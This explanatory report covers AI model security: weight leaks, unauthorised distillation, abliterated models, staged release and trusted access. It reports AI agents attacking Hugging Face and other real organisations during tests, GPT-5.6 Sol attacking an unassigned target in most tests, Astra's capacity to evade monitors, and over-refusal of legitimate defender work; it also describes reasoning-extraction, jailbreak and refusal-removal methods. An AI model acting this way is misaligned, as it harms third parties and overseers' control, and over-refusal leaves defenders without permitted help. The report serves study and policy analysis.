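The best-known leak was of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. Meta announced the models in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but the models kept circulating. They were base models, so they had no refusal training to remove. Four months after the leak, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

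In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of one of his company's older models, and that an employee of a customer with early access to the weights had leaked it.

As of December 2026, no leading developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. In October 2026, security testers got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages through flaws in other companies' software, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter. The episode shows that outsiders can get into a leading developer's systems, though reading a company's messages is very different from copying its models.

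The lack of a confirmed theft is only moderate evidence that none has happened. A thief who wants to keep using the weights has good reason to stay quiet, and a developer may not notice the theft or may choose not to disclose it.

### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. The technique is common and usually legitimate. For example, developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers unauthorised distillation, which often breaks the teacher's terms of use.

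The process has four main steps:

1. The student's developer starts with a model that has already learned general language from a large body of text.
2. The developer collects questions that exercise the skills it wants, such as writing software.
3. It sends the questions to the teacher, saves the answers and discards the bad ones, such as programs that do not run.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers.

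In the last step, the student processes a question and part of the teacher's answer, then assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual next token more likely. The usual measure of error adds up a penalty for every token in the answer:

error = −Σ log p(next token of the teacher's answer | question and answer so far)

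If the student gives the right token a probability of 10%, the penalty is −ln 0.10, or about 2.3. If training raises the probability to 80%, the penalty falls to about 0.2. After training on many thousands of answers, the student begins to answer new questions the way the original model does.

Researchers at Stanford University gave an early public demonstration of this kind of copying in March 2023 with a model called Alpaca. They collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and used them to train the smallest LLaMA model, for less than $600 in total. On simple tasks, Alpaca followed instructions much as the OpenAI model did. The researchers said it was not ready for general use because they had not designed adequate safety measures.

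The student can also learn from the teacher's judgements. The student writes several answers, the teacher grades them, and the grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Claude this way.

The most valuable training data is the teacher's reasoning, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. Developers of closed models usually show users only a summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal study of how much the full reasoning would add. The company trained some copies of a student model on what users normally see, including final answers and reasoning summaries, and other copies on the teacher's exact reasoning. Students trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests and kept their advantage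 after further reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

### Why the safeguards stay behind

A student learns from the examples in its training data. If a developer asks the teacher a million programming questions and nothing about weapons, the data will contain hardly any refusals, so the student will have little chance to learn when to refuse. The developer can also delete any refusals that do appear, along with other unwanted answers.

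Filters cannot transfer to the student model. The classifier stays on the teacher's servers, and when it blocks an answer, the student's developer receives an error message or nothing, neither of which would teach the student to block anything.

The teacher's filters keep some dangerous answers out of the training data, but the student may still acquire dangerous abilities. OpenAI points out that many harmless answers about programming and defending computers could teach skills that also work for attacks. A student could learn to find software flaws from a teacher that would refuse to attack anyone. The risk is probably smaller where an attacker needs specific facts that the teacher never discloses.

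The student's developer can still add its own safeguards. Anthropic writes that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the original's protections. This is correct about what the student inherits, but the finished model's behavior also depends on any safeguards its developer adds.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. More accusations followed that year.

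| Accuser and date | Accused | Claimed activity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | More than 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 customer requests passed to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts |
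| OpenAI, September | People linked to Moonshot, for a core part of the activity | About 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users during the main July campaign |
| Anthropic, October | Z.ai | Attempted distillation while developing its GLM-5.3 model |

Google also reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive advantage. In a memo to the US Congress, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models.

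These figures do not all measure the same thing. In Anthropic's September case, Moonshot allegedly passed its own customers' requests to Claude. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic linked one such request to China's army. A company can pass on requests just to give its customers better answers. It can also save those answers for training, but the number of requests does not show whether it did.

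The campaign against OpenAI was much smaller but aimed at hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the operators did not break its encryption or gain direct access to stored conversations. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many of the 16,000 attempts succeeded. About five in eight would have had to succeed to reach Anthropic's threshold of roughly 10,000 transcripts for a successful attack.

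Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model through distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September, after a joint warning from the NSA, FBI and CISA. The ministry argued that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment about the October accusation, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

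Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, because the accusers hold the account records. Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, observations by other firms. In the MiniMax case, the operators also moved nearly half their traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release during the campaign. This supports Anthropic's case, because thousands of unrelated customers would be unlikely to switch together, but it does not by itself identify MiniMax. For the July campaign, CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence against people associated with Moonshot.

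There is better independent evidence that the extraction OpenAI describes was possible, though it does not show that Moonshot did it. Tom's Hardware reports that security researchers recovered hidden reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, and that the same attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report.

The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China and claims that Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* is more cautious, saying that nobody knows how much of Kimi's advanced ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity. To find out, someone would have to train the same student model with and without the teacher's answers and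 compare the results, because the number of exchanges does not measure distillation's contribution.

A later allegation has even less evidence behind it. In October, the news site The Information cited unnamed people who said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's answers to train DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* found no public technical records confirming the claim, and neither the two companies nor OpenAI had publicly confirmed it.

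### Making distillation harder

Developers can prevent some distillation while the teacher model is still on their own servers. Closing accounts helps only briefly if the people distilling the model have thousands more. Just Security reports that within hours, new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic had banned, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that American companies' defences against misuse have had "mixed success", partly because stricter checks also make a product harder for ordinary customers to use.

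Anthropic and OpenAI have since focused on protecting their models' reasoning. On 12 October, Anthropic reported that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. It says the new classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of harmless requests.

OpenAI tested its defences with automated attackers that adapted their approach. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones, so the average number of attempts per success rose from about two to about 500. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI changed the model as well as the safeguards between these tests, and human attackers may find approaches that the automated ones did not.

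Hiding a model's reasoning also leaves its answers visible, and people can still train on them. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested defences that change the teacher model's output. One made the student model worse at some tasks but did not affect its ability to write code, and Jiang concludes that current defences of this kind cannot broadly prevent copying. Coding is also the area where OpenAI worries most that harmless answers could teach dangerous skills.

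### How safe are the models accused of copying?

GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model in Anthropic's October accusation, gives some cause for concern. According to The Tribune, Anthropic cited a US government assessment of it as the most capable at hacking of any model with published weights. In another test, which Mowshowitz's newsletter reported in November, GLM-5.3 broke into versions of Firefox that lacked the newest fixes. The attack cost about $1,000, and the model never refused. It worked against all six Firefox releases from 17 September to 26 October, although similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed.

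Yet GLM-5.3 apparently does refuse some requests, since a company has altered it to remove refusals. Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, sells the altered version for security work that other models decline, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The startup says the altered model still will not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. It also claims that the model's other abilities are unchanged, whereas Zhao and Dong's altered models lost some of theirs.

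A developer accused of copying can still train a model to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek is one such developer, and the original version of its V4.1 Flash refused about 92% of harmful requests in Prime Intellect's comparison. That figure cannot show how distillation affects refusals, because nobody has publicly established how much of the model came from distillation.

Models whose makers have not been accused of distillation also perform badly on safety tests. About three in five of the models that Tech Against Terrorism ranked in October failed its benchmark, so a poor score alone is not a sign of distillation. The available evidence fits a simpler explanation, that a distilled model's safety depends largely on how much work its own developer puts into making it safe.

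### How many altered models are online?

Altered versions of a model usually appear soon after its developer publishes the weights. CBS News, citing Tech Against Terrorism, reports that abliterated versions of popular models, which are altered to remove refusals, appear in less than three days. Last summer, altered versions of an Alibaba model were online within a day. Researchers ran one of them on a laptop, and it answered requests about producing a toxin and explosives.

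Estimates of the number of altered models vary widely. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 altered models in July. Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories there in late September that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. If these were counts of the same thing, the number would have more than quadrupled in about two months.

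More likely, they counted different things. A repository is a folder of files on the site, and people often publish one altered model in several repositories, for example in different compressed sizes. The larger figure also relies on uploaders' descriptions, so it can include models that never learned to refuse and some that still refuse despite the description. There was probably some real growth between July and September too, but these two figures cannot show how much.

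Neither figure measures how many different models there are, how capable they are or how many people use them. An old, small model counts as much as a recent one, even though Tech Against Terrorism says some abliterated models are only months behind the frontier. The ability of the best altered model matters more than the total when judging the danger.

### Safeguards meant to survive copying

Someone who copies a model can remove its refusals, so some researchers try to keep the model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the text used in the first stage of training. A model trained this way would provide less dangerous information even after its refusals were removed.

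For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They observed no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training.

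However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool, so an attacker with the right documents could get around part of the protection. The models were also small by frontier standards, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing knowledge from related science.

Filtering suits biology better than hacking because a developer can identify many of the documents that discuss dangerous pathogens, while hacking draws on ordinary programming, which a useful model has to learn. Moonshot has taken a different approach with the published weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, the company describes the model's hacking ability as "by design, below what our pipeline can produce". It plans to raise the level over time. Outsiders would need access to a stronger internal version to check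 how much ability Moonshot held back.

Other researchers try to build refusals that resist removal. Qi and colleagues (2024) re-examined two such defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack could make them fail. Such a defence has to work against every later attempt, because the developer cannot repair the copies. No published method reliably prevents removal, but slowing attackers down could still help, and Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to make models harder to abliterate before releasing them.

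### Should developers publish weights?

Supporters of open release argue that published weights allow outsiders to study and improve a model without its developer's permission. Much of the evidence about missing safeguards depends on access to weights. Zhao and Dong needed them to build Jinx, and FAR.AI needed them to measure the safety gap. Users of open models can also keep sensitive data on their own machines, and a company cannot withdraw a model they already have.

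Defenders benefit too. Moonshot argues that offering K3.1 Pro to everyone helps people who need dual-use abilities for defence. Hugging Face, for example, used open models to investigate the July attack after closed ones had refused to help. Trusted-access programmes could meet some of this need, but the victim of an attack may not have time to apply.

The case against open release is strongest for the most capable models. Transformer warns that Chinese developers' habit of publishing weights could spread dangerous abilities to people outside any government, and that these developers have much worse safety practices than American ones. Anthropic makes a similar point about distilled models. If a developer distils a closed model and publishes the student's weights, the teacher's abilities can reach people the teacher's developer would have refused to serve. An altered version of V4.1-Flash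 1017 was circulating by November. If the unverified claims about that model's training are true, some of Astra's abilities have already spread this way.

The Firefox test shows how attackers might use such a model. The attack relied partly on fixes that Mozilla had announced but not yet delivered to users, so even people who had installed every available update were exposed. Defenders could use the same model to find flaws earlier, but they would still have to fix them and distribute the fixes, while an attacker needs only one machine that is still vulnerable.

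Tech Against Terrorism proposes that public repositories ban models stripped of their safeguards, and that governments and developers pay for independent safety tests. It does not ask for an end to open release. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face welcomes the organisation's benchmark but says some of its recommendations are incompatible with open research and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. Hugging Face already removes some material that breaks its rules.

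Banning altered models would make them harder for casual users to find. It would do little against a determined attacker, who could alter the original in minutes or get a copy elsewhere, and it would also affect researchers who need such models for comparison. It is better to intervene before the original weights are published, when the developer can still hold them back. OpenAI ran its worst-case tests of gpt-oss at this stage. Such tests can miss abilities that better methods would later reveal, so a developer that publishes weights also has to consider what people will be able to do with them in a few years.

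## Who gets which version, and when?

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can do a staged release, giving access to a few people, seeing what happens, and then admitting more. The practice dates from 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, as a general precaution (Mowshowitz, *Claude Mythos*).

A frontier model typically goes first to the developer's staff, then to outside testers, then to vetted partners and finally to the public. The stages can overlap, and a model can stop at any of them. The table shows the usual arrangement at each stage.

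| Stage | Safeguards normally on | Who decides | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Trained refusal, monitoring and limits on which staff have access; filters vary | The developer | A short alignment review and tests of earlier checkpoints |
| Outside testers | Depends on the test; some testers get helpful-only models with no filters | The developer, by agreement with the tester | The developer's own results so far |
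| Vetted partners | Trained refusal, monitoring and filters outside the partner's field | The developer, sometimes after consulting a government | Tests of dangerous abilities and checks on the partner |
| General release | Every layer that the developer considers necessary | The developer's leadership, though a government can intervene | Full tests, attacks on the finished safeguards and experience from earlier stages |

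### Internal use

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. Anthropic had first spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment, its first such review before internal use of a model, according to *Section 1*, an online summary of the model's system card. A 24-hour review can include many automatic tests but can't find problems that appear only over weeks of ordinary work.

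OpenAI tightened its procedure after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Once an Astra model has passed the alignment evaluation, OpenAI restricts its use for an initial period before making it widely available to staff as a coding agent. If the monitoring system detects a problem, it pages people who can stop the work. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new rules.

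At this stage the developer decides whether its own model is safe, usually before any outsider has tested it. The people who make that decision work for the same company as the people who want to use the model.

### What outside testers receive

Before a model's release, outside testers may get more than 20 business days with it, less than a week, or no time at all, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

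Testers without early access must use the public product with its filters, and its limits on the number of requests can make their results too uncertain to use. Any danger they find has already reached users. More time lets testers design their own methods, fix mistakes and repeat experiments, but a longer test takes up the developer's staff time and may delay the release.

Charnock and colleagues also distinguish how much of a model testers can see. With black-box access, they can send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers all the internals and lets testers train the model further. A tester who sends questions to a helpful-only model with the classifiers off still has only black-box access, because removing safeguards does not expose the model's internals.

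OpenAI gave the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio an ordinary pre-release checkpoint of GPT-6 Astra, a helpful-only checkpoint and two versions with safeguards. It turned off the production classifiers for capability tests. Four private red-teaming companies tested the safeguards and were told which part of the system had blocked each request. OpenAI calls this grey-box access, but it would probably still be black-box by Charnock and colleagues' definition, because the feedback concerns the filters and not the model's internals.

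Which version testers get can change what they conclude. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed at each stage of making a biological weapon. Astra scored 63.3%, below the 80% mark that OpenAI takes from experts' most common answers, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is probably between the two. A tester who had only the refusing version and didn't adjust its score for refusals would have put Astra below the experts.

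SecureBio had a helpful-only checkpoint of Astra but reported its virology results from the ordinary one, leaving out the questions that Astra refused. Astra scored 57.8%, the highest SecureBio had seen on that test. Excluding refused questions can make a score misleading if those questions were not typical of the test.

AISI, a government institute, did not have enough time to complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when the model works as an agent. It also found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in long simulated cyberattacks, which would hamper monitoring that relied on them. AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitors, but it did not test whether the model would succeed.

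In return for access, testers may have to sign non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and rules on how they can use the model. Charnock and colleagues describe these as options for developers, and actual terms vary. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Such a condition protects trade secrets and security details but also gives the company under investigation some control over what the public learns.

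### Mythos Preview stays with partners

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because its abilities had increased so much. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic offered it instead to organisations that could use it to repair their own software.

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using it, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

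Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, according to *Section 1*. The company withheld the model based on its own judgement about hacking. This approach leaves more room for caution than a fixed rule, but the policy did not oblige Anthropic to withhold the next model of similar ability.

By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join, from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before getting access, which was sensible because contractors had already used the model without permission.

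The programme still had only about 200 members after the expansion, while Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to need such tools. Anthropic also expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. The partners' head start is useful only if they repair their software in that time. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

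### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to the public and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the new safeguards as robust enough for general use. The company is unlikely to have built them in a week, so they were probably almost finished by 2 June.

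Anthropic's evidence came largely from people who had tried to break the safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them. However, the partner's test used only single requests, and AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first test. Anthropic thinks preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and wants them to be slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

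Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation attempts. Flagged requests go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic made the biology filter much broader. Its earlier filters had blocked a narrow set of questions about weapons, and it was no longer certain that this was enough. One reason was a test of how well models could predict the effect of a genetic change on the assembly of a virus's outer shell, using viruses that carry gene therapies. Anthropic had not trained its Mythos-class models for this task, but they outperformed specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic chose to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 so that it could release Fable sooner, and planned to narrow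 the filter later.

Partners in Project Glasswing received the same weights as Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned another version for a small number of biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cyber safeguards still on. The two model names therefore cover at least three configurations, and neither group of specialists needs all the safeguards lifted.

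Lifting safeguards came with more record-keeping. Anthropic's policy was to keep all requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models' answers, for 30 days, including those of business customers and those sent through other companies' platforms. It promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person looked at it.

Three days after the release, a US export control directive barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, according to an Axios report relayed by 9to5Mac. Officials had already tried and failed to stop the release.

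Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide at the end of June, after the government relaxed the controls. Mythos 5 returned for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. Anthropic says the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the claimed jailbreak justified the suspension. The episode did show one advantage of staged release over published weights, since Anthropic could switch off a model already on sale and then switch it back on.

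### Astra's abilities arrive separately

In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its scale for hacking ability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at that level, and it released the model two days later.

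The most direct evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a target and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra developed a working attack on a web browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also took control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

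Irregular's results were less alarming. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges, which use real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra never broke into a fully hardened target.

Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top difficulty tier. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. OpenAI based its rating on the more worrying results, which is reasonable because a failed attack does not rule out an ability that a successful one has proved.

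OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the release, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Both relied on an internal report. OpenAI published a summary of that report, leaving out the details that might help attackers.

OpenAI also tested what Astra might do without a malicious user. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and placed a tempting target nearby, to see whether a model would attack it instead of doing its assigned work. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the target in 56% of the tests, and that Astra never did. The company later added a warning to Astra's system card that having no failures in such tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

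OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its trusted-access programme for cyber defenders, and planned to give paying ChatGPT users and software developers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Even these early users had full production cyber safeguards at first, and OpenAI reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers.

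### Trusted access

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced Daybreak's two tiers on 10 August. Daybreak Blue provides a general-purpose model without the filters that screen cybersecurity requests, but the model keeps its trained refusals. Daybreak Red provides models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work and that refuse less. Both tiers still include monitoring.

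OpenAI measured how often its models completed different kinds of security work with and without Daybreak Blue.

| Type of work | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a test attack to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks on a system | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models' completion rate for requests to find, analyse and repair flaws rose to 100%. For more advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws together, Sol completed 1.5% in its standard form and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while Astra completed 3.5% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new model in the Red tier, completed 95%. Removing filters is therefore enough for much defensive work, but the model's training still blocks the most dangerous requests until OpenAI changes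 the weights.

The specialised model did worse than Sol at finding and reporting flaws, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue.

Anthropic was already exempting some vetted users from its classifiers in February 2026, and it also separates access by field. By November, security teams could apply to a Cyber Verification Program and biologists to a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The cyber programme covers Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos, so a defender can work with fewer restrictions without using the most capable model.

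Business customers can also use Mythos without having open-ended conversations with it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a product that uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code for flaws and suggest repairs. This should leave less room for misuse than an open-ended conversation, although an attacker could still submit somebody else's code to find its flaws.

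The June promise to keep records has an exception. Some verified cyber customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing can keep it for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic has finished a system that would run automatic safety checks on data stored by the customer instead of by Anthropic. These users have fewer filters and Anthropic keeps fewer records of their use, so it depends more on having vetted them well.

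Governments can receive their own versions, such as Claude Gov, which Anthropic was not monitoring in February. Federal agencies were also among the planned users of Mythos 5, according to CyberScoop reporter Johnson. A government has good reasons not to let a private company's reviewers see its secret work, but the developer is then unlikely to notice misuse.

### Should outsiders have the same access as staff?

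Charnock and colleagues argue for giving outside testers more access than they usually get. If only a developer's staff can run the unsafeguarded version, the developer can publish only its best results, and nobody else can repeat the tests. Testers with deeper access could check the company's claims and might find dangerous abilities that its staff had missed. With more time and information, they could also identify and correct results that overstate a danger.

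The amount of access could depend on the model. For a minor update, Charnock and colleagues think black-box access and basic information might be enough. For a model with a sudden jump in ability, or one whose release depends on the test results, they suggest white-box access and comprehensive information. Astra seems to meet both of these conditions.

Every additional user is another possible source of leaks. A tester who could retrain a model and study its classifiers would learn how to get past them, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its design. Testers who work for several developers might unintentionally reveal one company's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, a malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack.

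They think developers can manage most of these risks. A developer can let testers examine some of a model's internals through a controlled interface without giving them the weights. It can also issue temporary accounts, limit each tester to the information the job requires, and record what they do. More elaborate tools can hide sensitive information from both sides, but these are not yet efficient enough for large-scale use.

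Experience so far somewhat supports wider access. About 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models without working biology filters, while METR's investigation at OpenAI involved three people. A small testing team adds few users by comparison, though each may get a more dangerous version than the contractors had.

Accidents may be a more immediate concern than leaks. Claude attacked real organisations during tests that involved an outside firm, Irregular. Excluding outsiders from testing would not remove that danger, because the attack on Hugging Face came from tests that OpenAI ran itself.

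Helpful-only access through the developer's own servers is the easiest to justify, because the developer can log every request and withdraw access at any time. White-box access could reveal more about a model, but it also leaves more of the model exposed, so the case for it depends on how well the controlled interfaces work.

### Defenders who meet refusals

Many defenders have complained that frontier models refuse to help with too much of their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the July attack, for example, so it had to use open ones.

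METR's investigators faced the same obstacle, but they were working with OpenAI, which could turn off the classifiers for them. Hugging Face had no such arrangement and needed answers soon after the intrusion.

Developers can reply that the two kinds of request look alike. An investigator may paste in an attacker's commands and ask what they do, and an attacker who wants to improve them may do the same. A model that accepted the user's explanation would be easy to fool. In Tech Against Terrorism's October benchmark, models gave usable help with terrorism far more often when the user claimed to be a safety researcher. Developers can avoid relying on such claims by checking who the user is before the conversation starts.

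Stricter safeguards stop some harmless requests. In SecureBio's tests, Astra's safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from about 1%. OpenAI acknowledged before the release that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended, including for defenders.

Most users may hardly notice Fable's safeguards. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. The safeguards mainly hinder people whose ordinary work resembles an attack, and these people are also the most likely to be needed during a real one.

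Daybreak Blue would probably have helped Hugging Face, because it covers malware analysis and responding to break-ins. But OpenAI introduced the tier about four weeks after the attack. OpenAI's cyber model at the time, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, and security researchers had complained about its refusals too.

A company can now apply to use OpenAI's Daybreak before it needs help, but it may use Daybreak only on systems and data that it owns, operates or has explicit permission to examine. The July attack also reached systems at other companies, so an investigator would need permission from those companies before using Daybreak to examine their systems.

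## Which access controls protect unsafeguarded versions?

Vetting determines who should have a less restricted model, but technical controls have to keep everyone else out and limit what the model itself can reach. Developers put these controls around the stored weights, the endpoints where people send requests, and the test environments.

Strong protection in one of these places does little to protect the others. The contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission sent requests to an endpoint and never accessed the weights. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in tests that OpenAI's own staff had started, so neither securing the weights nor checking users would have contained them.

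### The weights

According to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops but will probably confine them to data centres in future. Wherever the weights are, some staff need access to them to train, test and run the model.

In the system that Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and waits for a second person to approve the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited time. An attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password still lacks the key. Requiring a second approval makes it less likely that one compromised account or dishonest employee is enough to gain access, but it helps much less if colleagues approve every request out of habit.

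Anthropic has since reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing (always-on) access to systems that hold weights or customer data, which leaves attackers fewer accounts worth stealing.

Egress control, a limit on how much data or which data can leave a network, is useful even after an attacker has got in. It works because weights are very large. As an illustration, suppose that a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, which is a million megabytes:

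time to copy = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

Copying one terabyte of weights at 10 megabytes a second takes about 28 hours, so a thief could finish over a weekend. At 100 kilobytes a second, it takes about 116 days, which would give the security team much longer to notice. Even if the weights were compressed to a quarter of their size, copying them at the slower rate would take about 29 days.

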